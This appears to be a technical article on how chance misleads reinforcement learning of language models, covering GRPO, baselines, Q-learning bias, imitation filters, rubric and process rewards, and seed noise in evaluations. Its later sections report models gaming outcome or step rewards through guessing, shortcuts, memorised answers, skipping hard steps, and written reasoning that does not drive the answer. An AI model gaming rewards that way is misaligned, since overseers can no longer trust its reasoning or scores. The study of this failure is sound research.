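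The problem can be worse with more actions. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) constructs a case with two nearly equal good actions and a number of much worse ones. The policy soon learns to avoid the bad actions, and their probability shifts to the good ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, the policy comes to favor one of the two good actions more or less at random. By the time the probability of the bad actions is negligible, the favored action has nearly all the probability, and the policy may take an extremely long time to shift toward the other.

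To prevent this in Lattimore's example, the learning rate has to be at most proportional to the square of the gap between the two good actions, so halving the gap requires a learning rate four times smaller. A developer doesn't know the gap in advance, and such small updates would make training very slow. However, a lucky winner is most likely to persist when the gap is small. It is then almost as good as the best action, so each choice of it lowers the final score only slightly.

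Lattimore's proof uses a continuous-time approximation. A follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves a similar guarantee for ordinary step-by-step training if the learning rate is small enough, a requirement Lattimore calls "disappointing". *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes this requirement, though the maximum learning rate still shrinks in proportion as the number of actions grows. This need not conflict with Lattimore's bad case, which requires more actions as the run gets longer.

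All these results treat each action's score as a separate number. In a neural network, an update for one answer also changes the scores of others, which could make a neglected answer more likely or even less likely. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the convergence proof to scores calculated from shared features, but only when those features meet certain conditions, and this setting is still much simpler than a language model.

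### Why subtracting a baseline helps

The natural gradient commits too early because every positive reward makes the action that earned it more likely. A baseline, an amount subtracted from each reward before the update, can prevent this. In the two-action case, the policy's average reward at the start is 0.85. Using this as the baseline changes the reward to −0.15 for the worse action and +0.15 for the better one. Whichever action the policy samples first, the update then lowers the worse action's probability from 50% to about 43%.

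*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's true average reward, called the value baseline, restores convergence to the best action with probability 1. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. Their variance stays unbounded here, although researchers had usually justified baselines as reducing it.

Chung and colleagues found that reducing variance can lead to a worse policy. They tested three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best action less than 1% of the time. With the baseline that minimizes variance, some of 15 runs settled on the 0.7 action, because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and training then reinforces the action when it is sampled. With the value baseline, all the runs they show reached the best action.

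The guarantee in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* requires a baseline equal to the current policy's true average reward, which developers can only estimate. With noisy rewards, the proof also needs a learning rate calculated from the action's probability and the true difference between its reward and that average, which developers don't know either. Without that learning rate, an unlucky reward for a good action, or a lucky one for a bad action, can worsen the policy more than the other updates improve it.

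### Small groups in GRPO

GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline estimate. It follows the plain gradient, without dividing by the probability of the answer, so the theorem about the natural gradient does not apply. With two actions and fixed rewards, GRPO can't favour the worse action. If a group contains both actions, the better one scores above the mean and the worse one below it. If a group contains only one action, all rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero.

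Such silent groups are common. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applied this formula to the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. A silent group neither strengthens nor corrects a lucky habit. If the probability of a good approach has fallen to one in a thousand, a group of eight has only a 0.8% chance of containing it.

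The danger is greater when there are more than two kinds of answer, because a group can then produce an update without containing the best one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let μ be the probability of a correct answer and τ the probability of a correct answer by some rare approach. A group of N rollouts produces an update but misses the rare approach with probability

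(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare approach, and the other two remove the groups that produce no update. If half of all answers are correct and the rare approach accounts for 5% of all answers, the chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare approach is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Groups of two often produce no update, and groups of 32 usually contain the rare approach. Groups of eight produce an update nearly every time but usually miss the rare approach.

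Training can improve accuracy while narrowing the range of correct answers, because a correct approach that the group missed can become less likely. Suppose the common correct approach starts at 45%, the rare one at 5% and wrong answers at 50%. If an update raises the common approach's score by 0.5 and lowers the score of wrong answers by 0.5, the total probability of a correct answer rises from 50% to about 72%. The rare approach's score stays the same, but its probability falls to about 4.6% because the common approach gains more probability than wrong answers lose.

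Over many steps, this process favours whatever was common at the start. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO widens, in expectation, the gap in probability between a more likely correct answer and a less likely one, because the policy samples and reinforces the more likely one more often. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found the same pattern in a trained model, where GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct answers that were already likely and almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

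Plyusov and colleagues compared groups of 2, 8 and 32 answers in language-model training. Groups of eight gave better accuracy on a single attempt than groups of two, but solved fewer problems when the model had 256 attempts at each. Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which most answers are right. With groups of eight, it raised the proportion of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The lost variety will affect a developer who samples many answers and checks them, but may hardly affect a company that uses only the model's first answer.

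Other experiments had mixed results on group size. On a small test task in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's final error was 19.4% with groups of 4, 19.8% with 8, 9.2% with 16, 4.4% with 32 and 5.6% with 64. In a separate test, removing silent groups from training raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Silent groups have no advantages to learn from, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies in them, and it probably keeps neglected answers available.

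*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO on classical control tasks and found that groups of 8 generally did better than groups of 16 to 128. Larger groups allow fewer updates for the same number of environment steps. Returns in those tasks may also vary more with the situations an attempt runs into than with the quality of the policy, which would make the group average a poor baseline. Using a larger group therefore doesn't guarantee that training will avoid lucky updates.

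### When the right answer is itself uncertain

GRPO can also misdirect a policy that keeps sampling every alternative. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

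With standard GRPO, the models became extremely overconfident. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, the policy learned to give the lowest available probability to every event whose true probability was below one half and the highest to every event whose true probability was above it. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to predict whether altering one gene would strongly affect a particular feature of a cell. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 29 percentage points with standard GRPO and about 4 points when they removed the division by the group's standard deviation. The two versions were almost equally accurate at predicting which outcome was more likely.

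A group of two rollouts shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one rollout predicts 70% while the other predicts 90%. The 90% prediction earns 0.25 more reward if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.15 less, so training on the plain difference in reward would favour the 70% prediction.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two leaves only the sign of the difference in reward, so the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, however large the margin. The more confident prediction wins 70% of the time, so training reinforces it. A prediction of 99% then beats one of 90% for the same reason. Further sampling makes this worse because the average update is in the wrong direction.

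*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, shows that the division can also distort predictions by making them too cautious or by shifting probability between outcomes. It leaves out the division and subtracts only the group mean.

### Overestimated values in Q-learning

Methods that learn the value of each action have a different problem with luck. Q-learning estimates the value of every action in every situation. After taking an action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimated value available in the next situation, usually discounted because it lies in the future. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), and these updates carry the excess into the estimates for earlier actions. This is called maximization bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation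 for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this systematic overestimation as a prime cause of failed training.

Consider an agent that can stop and receive a reward of 0, or continue and choose among ten actions. Each action gives an average reward of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the agent should stop. After one try of each action, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.44, so continuing looks better than stopping. After 100 tries of each, the highest estimate still averages about 0.05. It takes about 240 tries of each action for that average to fall below zero.

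This kind of luck partly corrects itself. When an agent overestimates an action, it tries that action more often, and the results bring the estimate down. An underestimate can last much longer because the agent stops trying the action. Q-learning agents therefore usually make some choices at random, to keep testing actions that currently look poor.

Correction can still be very slow. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt simulated a roulette player who could walk away or place any of 170 $1 bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. After every action had been updated 100,000 times, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. The errors compounded because each update used the highest current estimate as the value of playing on. With a discount of 5% per step, an error repeated at every step can grow up to twentyfold. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the estimates to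 about $9.60.

The solution in van Hasselt's 2010 paper is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and to learn each from separate experience:

1. After each action, the program chooses at random which set to update.
2. If it chooses A, it finds the next action with the highest estimate in A.
3. It takes that action's value from B and uses it to update A.
4. If it chooses B, the two sets swap roles.

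The luck that made an action look best in A does not affect its estimate in B. In the example with ten actions, the estimate from B averages −0.1 however often A picks an action that was only lucky, so the agent has no false reason to continue. In the roulette simulation, double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning.

Double estimation, which uses one estimate to choose an action and another to value it, removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. When the chosen action isn't the best, the second estimate is right for that action but too low for the best available value. The method works like scoring a selected checkpoint on a held-out set. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), which returns to the two-estimate idea for neural networks, still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning. GRPO avoids this particular bias during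 training because it compares rewards the rollouts received and never takes a maximum over estimated values.

### Copying the lucky attempts

Some methods replace reinforcement learning with imitation. They collect many attempts, record how each ended, and train a model to act as the successful ones did. This works when the same actions always lead to the same result. When chance affects the result, though, the best results may come from bad decisions.

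Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.5. In 1,000 attempts split equally between the two, about 50 gambles succeed. If a developer keeps only attempts with a reward above 1, those 50 are all that remain, and a model that imitates them will always gamble. Its average reward will be 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the mixture that produced the data. Collecting a million attempts would give the same result, because the filter removes the failed gambles, which are needed to estimate the odds.

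Maximizing average reward uses the failed attempts too. Each safe attempt scores 0.25 above the mixture's average of 0.75. The 50 winning gambles each score 4.25 above it and the 450 losing ones 0.75 below, so gambles score 0.25 below it on average. Reinforcing each attempt in proportion to these differences teaches the policy to play safe. The filter's threshold also matters. If the developer keeps every attempt with a return of at least 1, about 91% of the kept attempts are safe, and repeating the process would soon make the gamble rare.

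*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies a more flexible kind of imitation, in which models such as Decision Transformer learn which actions preceded each level of return and the user then asks for a particular return. In one test case, the model can choose a safe action that always returns 1 or either of two gambles with negative average returns. A third of the recorded attempts that returned 1 had used a gamble with an average return of −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

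They prove that imitation can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached it gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. A return of 5 in the example above fails this condition because it implies that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, groups attempts that reflect similar behaviour and differ only in what the environment happened to do. It then labels every attempt with its group's average return and trains the imitating model on those labels. Winning and losing gambles would both get the label 0.5.

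The researchers compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns values. The table shows each method's best average performance, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a chancy opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues note that most standard tests of such methods had been nearly free of chance, which hid the problem.

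GRPO learns from failures as well as successes, so it avoids the filter's mistake, but dividing by the standard deviation can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the gamble gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and so averages 2, twice the reward of the safe action. In a group with one attempt of each kind, the safe action gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, and dividing by the standard deviation gives each of those results the same weight as the rare large reward. Training then favours the safe action despite its lower average. The same bias occurs in a group of eight split evenly between the two actions. It can't occur when every reward is 1 or 0, because the action that succeeds more often then also has the higher average reward.

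## Whether lucky right answers are reinforced over sound reasoning

Faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer by chance. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model's answer to a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets. In one pair, two south poles faced each other, so the magnets repelled. The model wrote that they attracted each other but still picked the right option. An outcome reward gives that response the same score as one with correct reasoning. Whether training strengthens faulty reasoning depends on how often it leads to right answers and on what other reasoning the model produces.

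### How many right answers are lucky

Suppose a policy can solve a fraction s of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, so the share of its right answers that come from luck is

lucky share = ((1 − s) ÷ 4) ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ 4)

A policy that solves 10% of the questions gets another 22.5% right by guessing, so luck accounts for 69% of its right answers. A policy that solves 60% gets another 10% by guessing, so luck accounts for only 14%. The table gives the lucky share for other numbers of options.

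| Questions the policy can solve | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 47% |
| 30% | 54% | 37% | 19% |
| 60% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that two small models gave right answers with flawed reasoning more often when questions had fewer options. Such answers, identified by a language model and then human checkers, made up 24.1% of responses when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. The quality of the wrong options mattered about as much. On a set of medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones reduced the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoid the problem by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them without options.

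Models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning on open questions. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check three models' right answers to mathematics problems. Between 20% and 40% of the answers contained a logically invalid step.

Many of those steps have little to do with guessing. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws in right answers from a small model. The largest group, with 34 cases, was skipped conditions, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Another 15 were errors that couldn't affect the answer, and 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which the researchers call "Miracle Steps", the correct expression appeared after confused working. The share of right answers with a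 flaw therefore overstates the share a model got by luck.

### The argument that training favours sound reasoning

Training reinforces lucky guesses but also discourages the guesses that fail. Suppose a policy solves a four-option question on 10% of its rollouts and guesses on the rest. The average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so in a large group every right answer gets an advantage of +1.44 and every wrong one gets −0.69. Three-quarters of the guesses are wrong, so the average advantage of a guess is −0.16. Solving always gets +1.44, so training shifts probability from guessing to solving, even though guesses produced most of the right answers.

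Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let c be the probability that a rollout's reasoning is sound, meaning accurate and complete. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in GRPO are

sound reasoning: (1 − c) × (α − β) ÷ σ

flawed reasoning: −c × (α − β) ÷ σ

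If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so the average update makes sound reasoning more likely. The theorem also assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable. The formula has the same form as Rad and colleagues' result for verifier errors, because a right answer with flawed reasoning is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning.

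Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often and flawed reasoning does so less often. They acknowledge that α may not always exceed β. During pretraining, a model can pick up a bias that happens to produce right answers, and reinforcement learning may then strengthen that bias.

To test their theory, the researchers modified Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Pass@K gives a lot of credit to guessing when K is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The modified measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. A language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times.

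The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The judge may have been biased towards the fuller explanations that trained models tend to write, though the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

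*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also became better at finding the first mistake in it. On records of agents at work, accuracy at locating that mistake rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length and by 2.5 points for one that doesn't. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, perhaps because agents often fail by leaving something out, and then there is no single wrong step to find.

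### When guessing pays as well as trying

The theorem compares sound reasoning with flawed reasoning, but a policy can only attempt sound reasoning, and the attempt may fail. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies this problem in a task where a model judges whether a program is faulty. The model can call the program correct, which no test can confirm, or call it faulty and give an input on which it fails, which a test can check. Suppose calling the program correct earns a reward of b, and trying to find a fault earns a reward of r with probability p. On faulty programs, training favours calling the program correct if b is greater than p × r.

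On a four-option question, a random guess scores 0.25 on average. Guessing therefore earns more reward than reasoning if working through the question leads to the right option less than a quarter of the time, which can happen when the wrong options match common mistakes. A policy whose reasoning improves with practice may later exceed 25%. *Honesty Is a Race* compared two rewards that had the same expected value at the start of training but produced opposite results. One rewarded a claimed fault only if a checker confirmed it. The other was given at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, so getting better at finding faults did not increase the reward.

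Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that shortcuts can succeed about as often as proper attempts. They examined eleven models' answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A solution counted as a shortcut if it replaced the essential derivation with guessing, numerical search or a check of a remembered answer. Depending on the model, shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers. Their figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts were right about 43% of the time and its other solutions about 42%, so an outcome reward would do almost nothing to favor derivations in that model on such problems. The figures also imply rates of about 7% for shortcuts and 14% for other solutions from GPT-4.1, a much weaker model.

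Ren and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the shortcuts. Shortcuts became less common between some model versions and more common between others. On a shared set of problems, the proportion of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

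### Guesses and shortcuts

Random guessing fails on average when the policy repeats it on new questions, so testing on a held-out set reveals it. A shortcut can work reliably on the training tasks and fail only on tasks that differ from them. Outcome rewards can strengthen such a shortcut even when the theorem's condition holds at the start.

Suppose 30% of rollouts reason soundly and are right 80% of the time, 10% use a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and the other 60% are muddled and right 10% of the time. Flawed reasoning as a whole is right only 22% of the time, so α is well above β. The average reward is about 0.40, so training reinforces both sound reasoning and the shortcut, but the shortcut more strongly. Once the muddled rollouts have almost disappeared, the average reward is between 0.80 and 0.95. Sound reasoning is then below average, and training starts to replace it with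 the shortcut.

Guo, Ge and colleagues produced a shortcut of this kind by cutting ten-option questions to two options and varying which wrong option they kept. The model trained with the wrong option least likely to mislead Qwen2-7B soon got many training questions right on every attempt and wrote shorter responses. It then scored 39.9% on a ten-option test, compared with 47.0% for the model trained with the most misleading option. A random guess had a 50% chance of being right in both versions of the training questions, so guessing alone can't explain the difference. Ruling out one obviously wrong option worked in training but helped little on a test with nine wrong options.

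Making the wrong options more tempting also helped more than removing the options. When Guo, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on medical questions, its average score was 40.9% with the original questions, 42.6% with more tempting wrong options and 40.8% with open-ended questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores in the same order were 49.5%, 51.9% and 50.5%.

Repeated training on the same question can also lead a policy to memorize an answer it first guessed. If the policy cannot solve the question, its guesses have an average advantage of zero. But the answer key is fixed, so if the answer is B, every rollout that picks B earns the reward and B becomes more likely. Memorizing the answer doesn't help the policy with new questions.

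### Flawed answers over a training run

Two studies tracked the reasoning behind right answers during training and got different results. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics questions and found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, though slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

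Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that about 30% of right answers came from flawed reasoning throughout the run, while accuracy steadily improved. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of Wen and colleagues, who expected flawed reasoning to reach the right answer less often as training progressed. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Sound solutions then grow from 14% to 42% of all rollouts, and flawed solutions with right answers grow from 6% to 18%. The share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer therefore rises from 7% to 31%. The policy may have learned shortcuts that work, or its remaining flaws may have become less serious, such as small slips in otherwise good solutions. The two studies used different models and different judges, so they don't establish which result is typical.

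Rewarding a lucky answer doesn't always make it more common. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) looked at questions that small models initially got right less than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on 25.6% of these questions during training. On another 30.2%, it earned some rewards but was still right less than 10% of the time at the end.

The stuck questions didn't improve even when the researchers made sure that every group of eight answers contained exactly one right answer, reusing earlier ones where necessary, so scarce rewards were not the reason they were stuck. A language model rated the reasoning behind right answers much lower for these questions than for those that improved, and the difference grew during training. In one right answer, the model being trained treated a three-dimensional region as a square and multiplied its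 area by an unexplained factor of one-eighth.

Updates from the stuck questions also had little in common with updates from the rest of the training data, so progress elsewhere didn't carry over to them. With longer training, the reward on some stuck questions suddenly jumped while validation accuracy fell, which is consistent with the model memorizing the answers. These experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

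### Answers that don't depend on the written reasoning

A model can also reach an answer without using the reasoning it writes down. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures to study this:

- Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) cuts the reasoning off after each token and compares the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. The differences are averaged over all the cuts. A CIR near zero means that the model would have given the same answer anyway.
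- Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to stand alone. A second model predicts the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. SR is the proportion of cases in which the two predictions agree.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with outcome rewards. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model was as accurate as the one that wrote out its reasoning or slightly more so, by about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, the model that wrote out its reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

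The model may have worked out the answer internally or remembered it, so a low CIR is not evidence of luck. Mang and colleagues asked a model for answers without any reasoning and collected the 64 most probable ones. On problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, the right answer was among them 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. They think memorization probably contributes, but the evidence is only a correlation. Someone reading the solution could not tell whether the model could solve a similar problem it hadn't seen.

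Outcome rewards may remove the reasoning altogether. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained to predict which research ideas would succeed stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. Starting from worked examples prevented this with one training method, but with another the reasoning still shrank. Yu and colleagues also found that worked examples helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, giving the model 64 examples before reinforcement learning raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65.

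### Scoring the steps

A process reward scores the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. In principle, it can withhold credit from a lucky guess or from a shortcut that always works in training. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback on mathematical word problems in 2022. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023, which *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes as an early form of process supervision.

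Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a rubric for each training question, listing what a valid solution must establish. A small model then scored every response from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and this score replaced the outcome reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each type of reward and gave it 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem. It found a right answer with valid reasoning for 26.7% of the problems when trained with outcome rewards and 62.6% when trained with rubric rewards. Scores that counted right answers regardless of reasoning were 31.2 points higher with outcome rewards and 21.3 points higher with rubric rewards.

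Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions leave more room for slips. Gemini wrote the rubrics and verified the results, but human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The experiment shows that outcome rewards left many flaws that another reward could remove, but not that outcome training had created them.

Ding and colleagues kept the outcome reward and added a penalty for flawed reasoning. A sound right answer earns 1, a flawed right answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. While wrong answers outnumber sound ones, the group average is below zero, so training still reinforces flawed right answers. Once sound answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and training discourages flawed right answers. The researchers chose this design because flawed solutions seemed to help a weak model make early progress.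 It reduced the share of flawed answers, improved accuracy and added less than 20% to the training time.

Judging steps is harder than comparing a final answer with a key. Some of the judges Ding and colleagues tested flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. Of the responses that Mang and colleagues' scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed. Ren and colleagues' judges missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions experts considered clean. If 30% of solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning and a judge made errors at those rates, about 39% of the solutions it flagged would be sound, and about 17% of those it passed would be flawed.

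A policy can also learn to exploit a step score. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model began to write only steps it was confident about and skip the difficult ones, and its progress stalled. A program can prevent some of these errors in fields where it can check the steps exactly. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) did this for chess. A model trained only on outcomes had chosen the right move but misidentified captures and repeatedly claimed a "forced checkmate in 10". With checkable rewards for the steps, the model correctly explained that the move was immediate checkmate.

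A developer can also keep the step judge out of training and use it only to choose between finished models, so that the policy never learns to exploit it. This may change which model is chosen. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, 48.1% to Kimi-K3's 46.9%, but Kimi-K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% when they counted only right answers without a shortcut.

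## How large run-to-run noise is compared with real differences

A lead of 1.2 points, like GPT-5.5's over Kimi-K3, is evidence of a better model only if chance rarely moves scores by that much. If the true scores of comparable candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the shrinkage formula implies that, on average, only 14% of a lead is real when noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 94% when it has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Work published in 2026 includes noise figures close to both.

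A developer choosing among saved checkpoints needs to know how noisy the tests are. A researcher comparing training methods also needs to know how much results vary between training runs of the same recipe.

### Lessons from games and simulated robots

Researchers met this problem in games and simulated robots before they used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) used one algorithm ten times to train a simulated animal to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test.

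Chance can produce such a result fairly easily. An average of five runs has a standard error equal to 45% of the standard deviation of the runs' final scores, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 63% of that standard deviation. Ten runs can be split into two equal groups in 126 ways, and in the most lopsided split the averages differ by about 1.5 standard deviations. The demonstration doesn't show how often two groups will disagree, but many papers of the time compared algorithms on five runs or fewer.

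In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues (2018) used power analysis to calculate how many runs a researcher needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The number depends on the spread of scores across runs, which a small pilot study tends to underestimate. If scores are normally distributed, half of all three-run pilots underestimate the spread by at least 17%, which leads the researcher to plan too few runs.

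*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends that researchers who can do only a few runs report a range of plausible values instead of a single average. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging.

Some papers have reported a method's highest score during training instead of its final score, which inflates the result in the same way as choosing a checkpoint without a held-out set. Agarwal and colleagues found that scoring an older Atari-playing agent by lenient rules like this one reproduced most of the gains that later methods had reported over it.

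### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two recipes, a researcher can train each one n times, where

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ effect)²

The effect is the true difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the recipes are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in both averages. The table shows the number of runs per recipe, rounded up, with a minimum of two.

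| Spread between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 99 | 393 |
| 2 points | 3 | 16 | 63 |
| 1 point | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The formula treats the spread as known. Researchers with only a few runs have to estimate it from those runs, so the smallest numbers in the table are too low. Where the formula gives 4 runs, a standard t-test needs about 6.

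In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) assumes a spread of about 5 points and concludes that most small gains reported for reinforcement learning would not hold up under this calculation. Verma considers a 2-point gain from a single run too weak to count as a result. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed spread, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread. If the spread is half a point, a few runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain.

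Verma also warns that the standard deviation in the formula must be the spread between independent training runs. The standard error of a finite test and the variation in score between checkpoints of one run measure different things. *Signal and Noise* proposed using the variation between checkpoints as a low-compute substitute for repeated training, but a run's score can settle smoothly at a level that another seed would not reach.

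Researchers can reduce the variation between runs as well as add more runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, models stored in a compressed 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as models in the usual 16-bit format, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Verma presents this as one measured case, and compression may not have the same effect elsewhere.

Most teams cannot afford a large number of runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write code, and each full run without tools occupied 256 processors for about 44 hours. Comparing two recipes with sixteen runs each would take about 360,000 processor-hours.

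### Retesting published reasoning models

Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated tests, which take far less compute than training. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, then tested a larger group ten times each on AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points. The standard deviations in the larger group ranged from 0 to 8.9 points. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, learned to reason from worked solutions by the larger DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The usual formula for 30 questions gives a standard error of 8.3 points. The measured figure is lower because the model faced the same questions each time, and it solved some of them almost always and others almost never.

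By these two figures, sampling of answers accounts for roughly a third of the variance (4.8² ÷ 8.3²), and the choice of questions accounts for the rest. Averaging ten runs of the test reduces the sampling error from 4.8 points to 1.5. It leaves an uncertainty of about 6.7 points in how the model would score on other sets of 30 such questions, though much of this cancels when comparing two similar models on the same questions.

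Several teams had used reinforcement learning to improve this model. The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten tests for each AIME competition and three for MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
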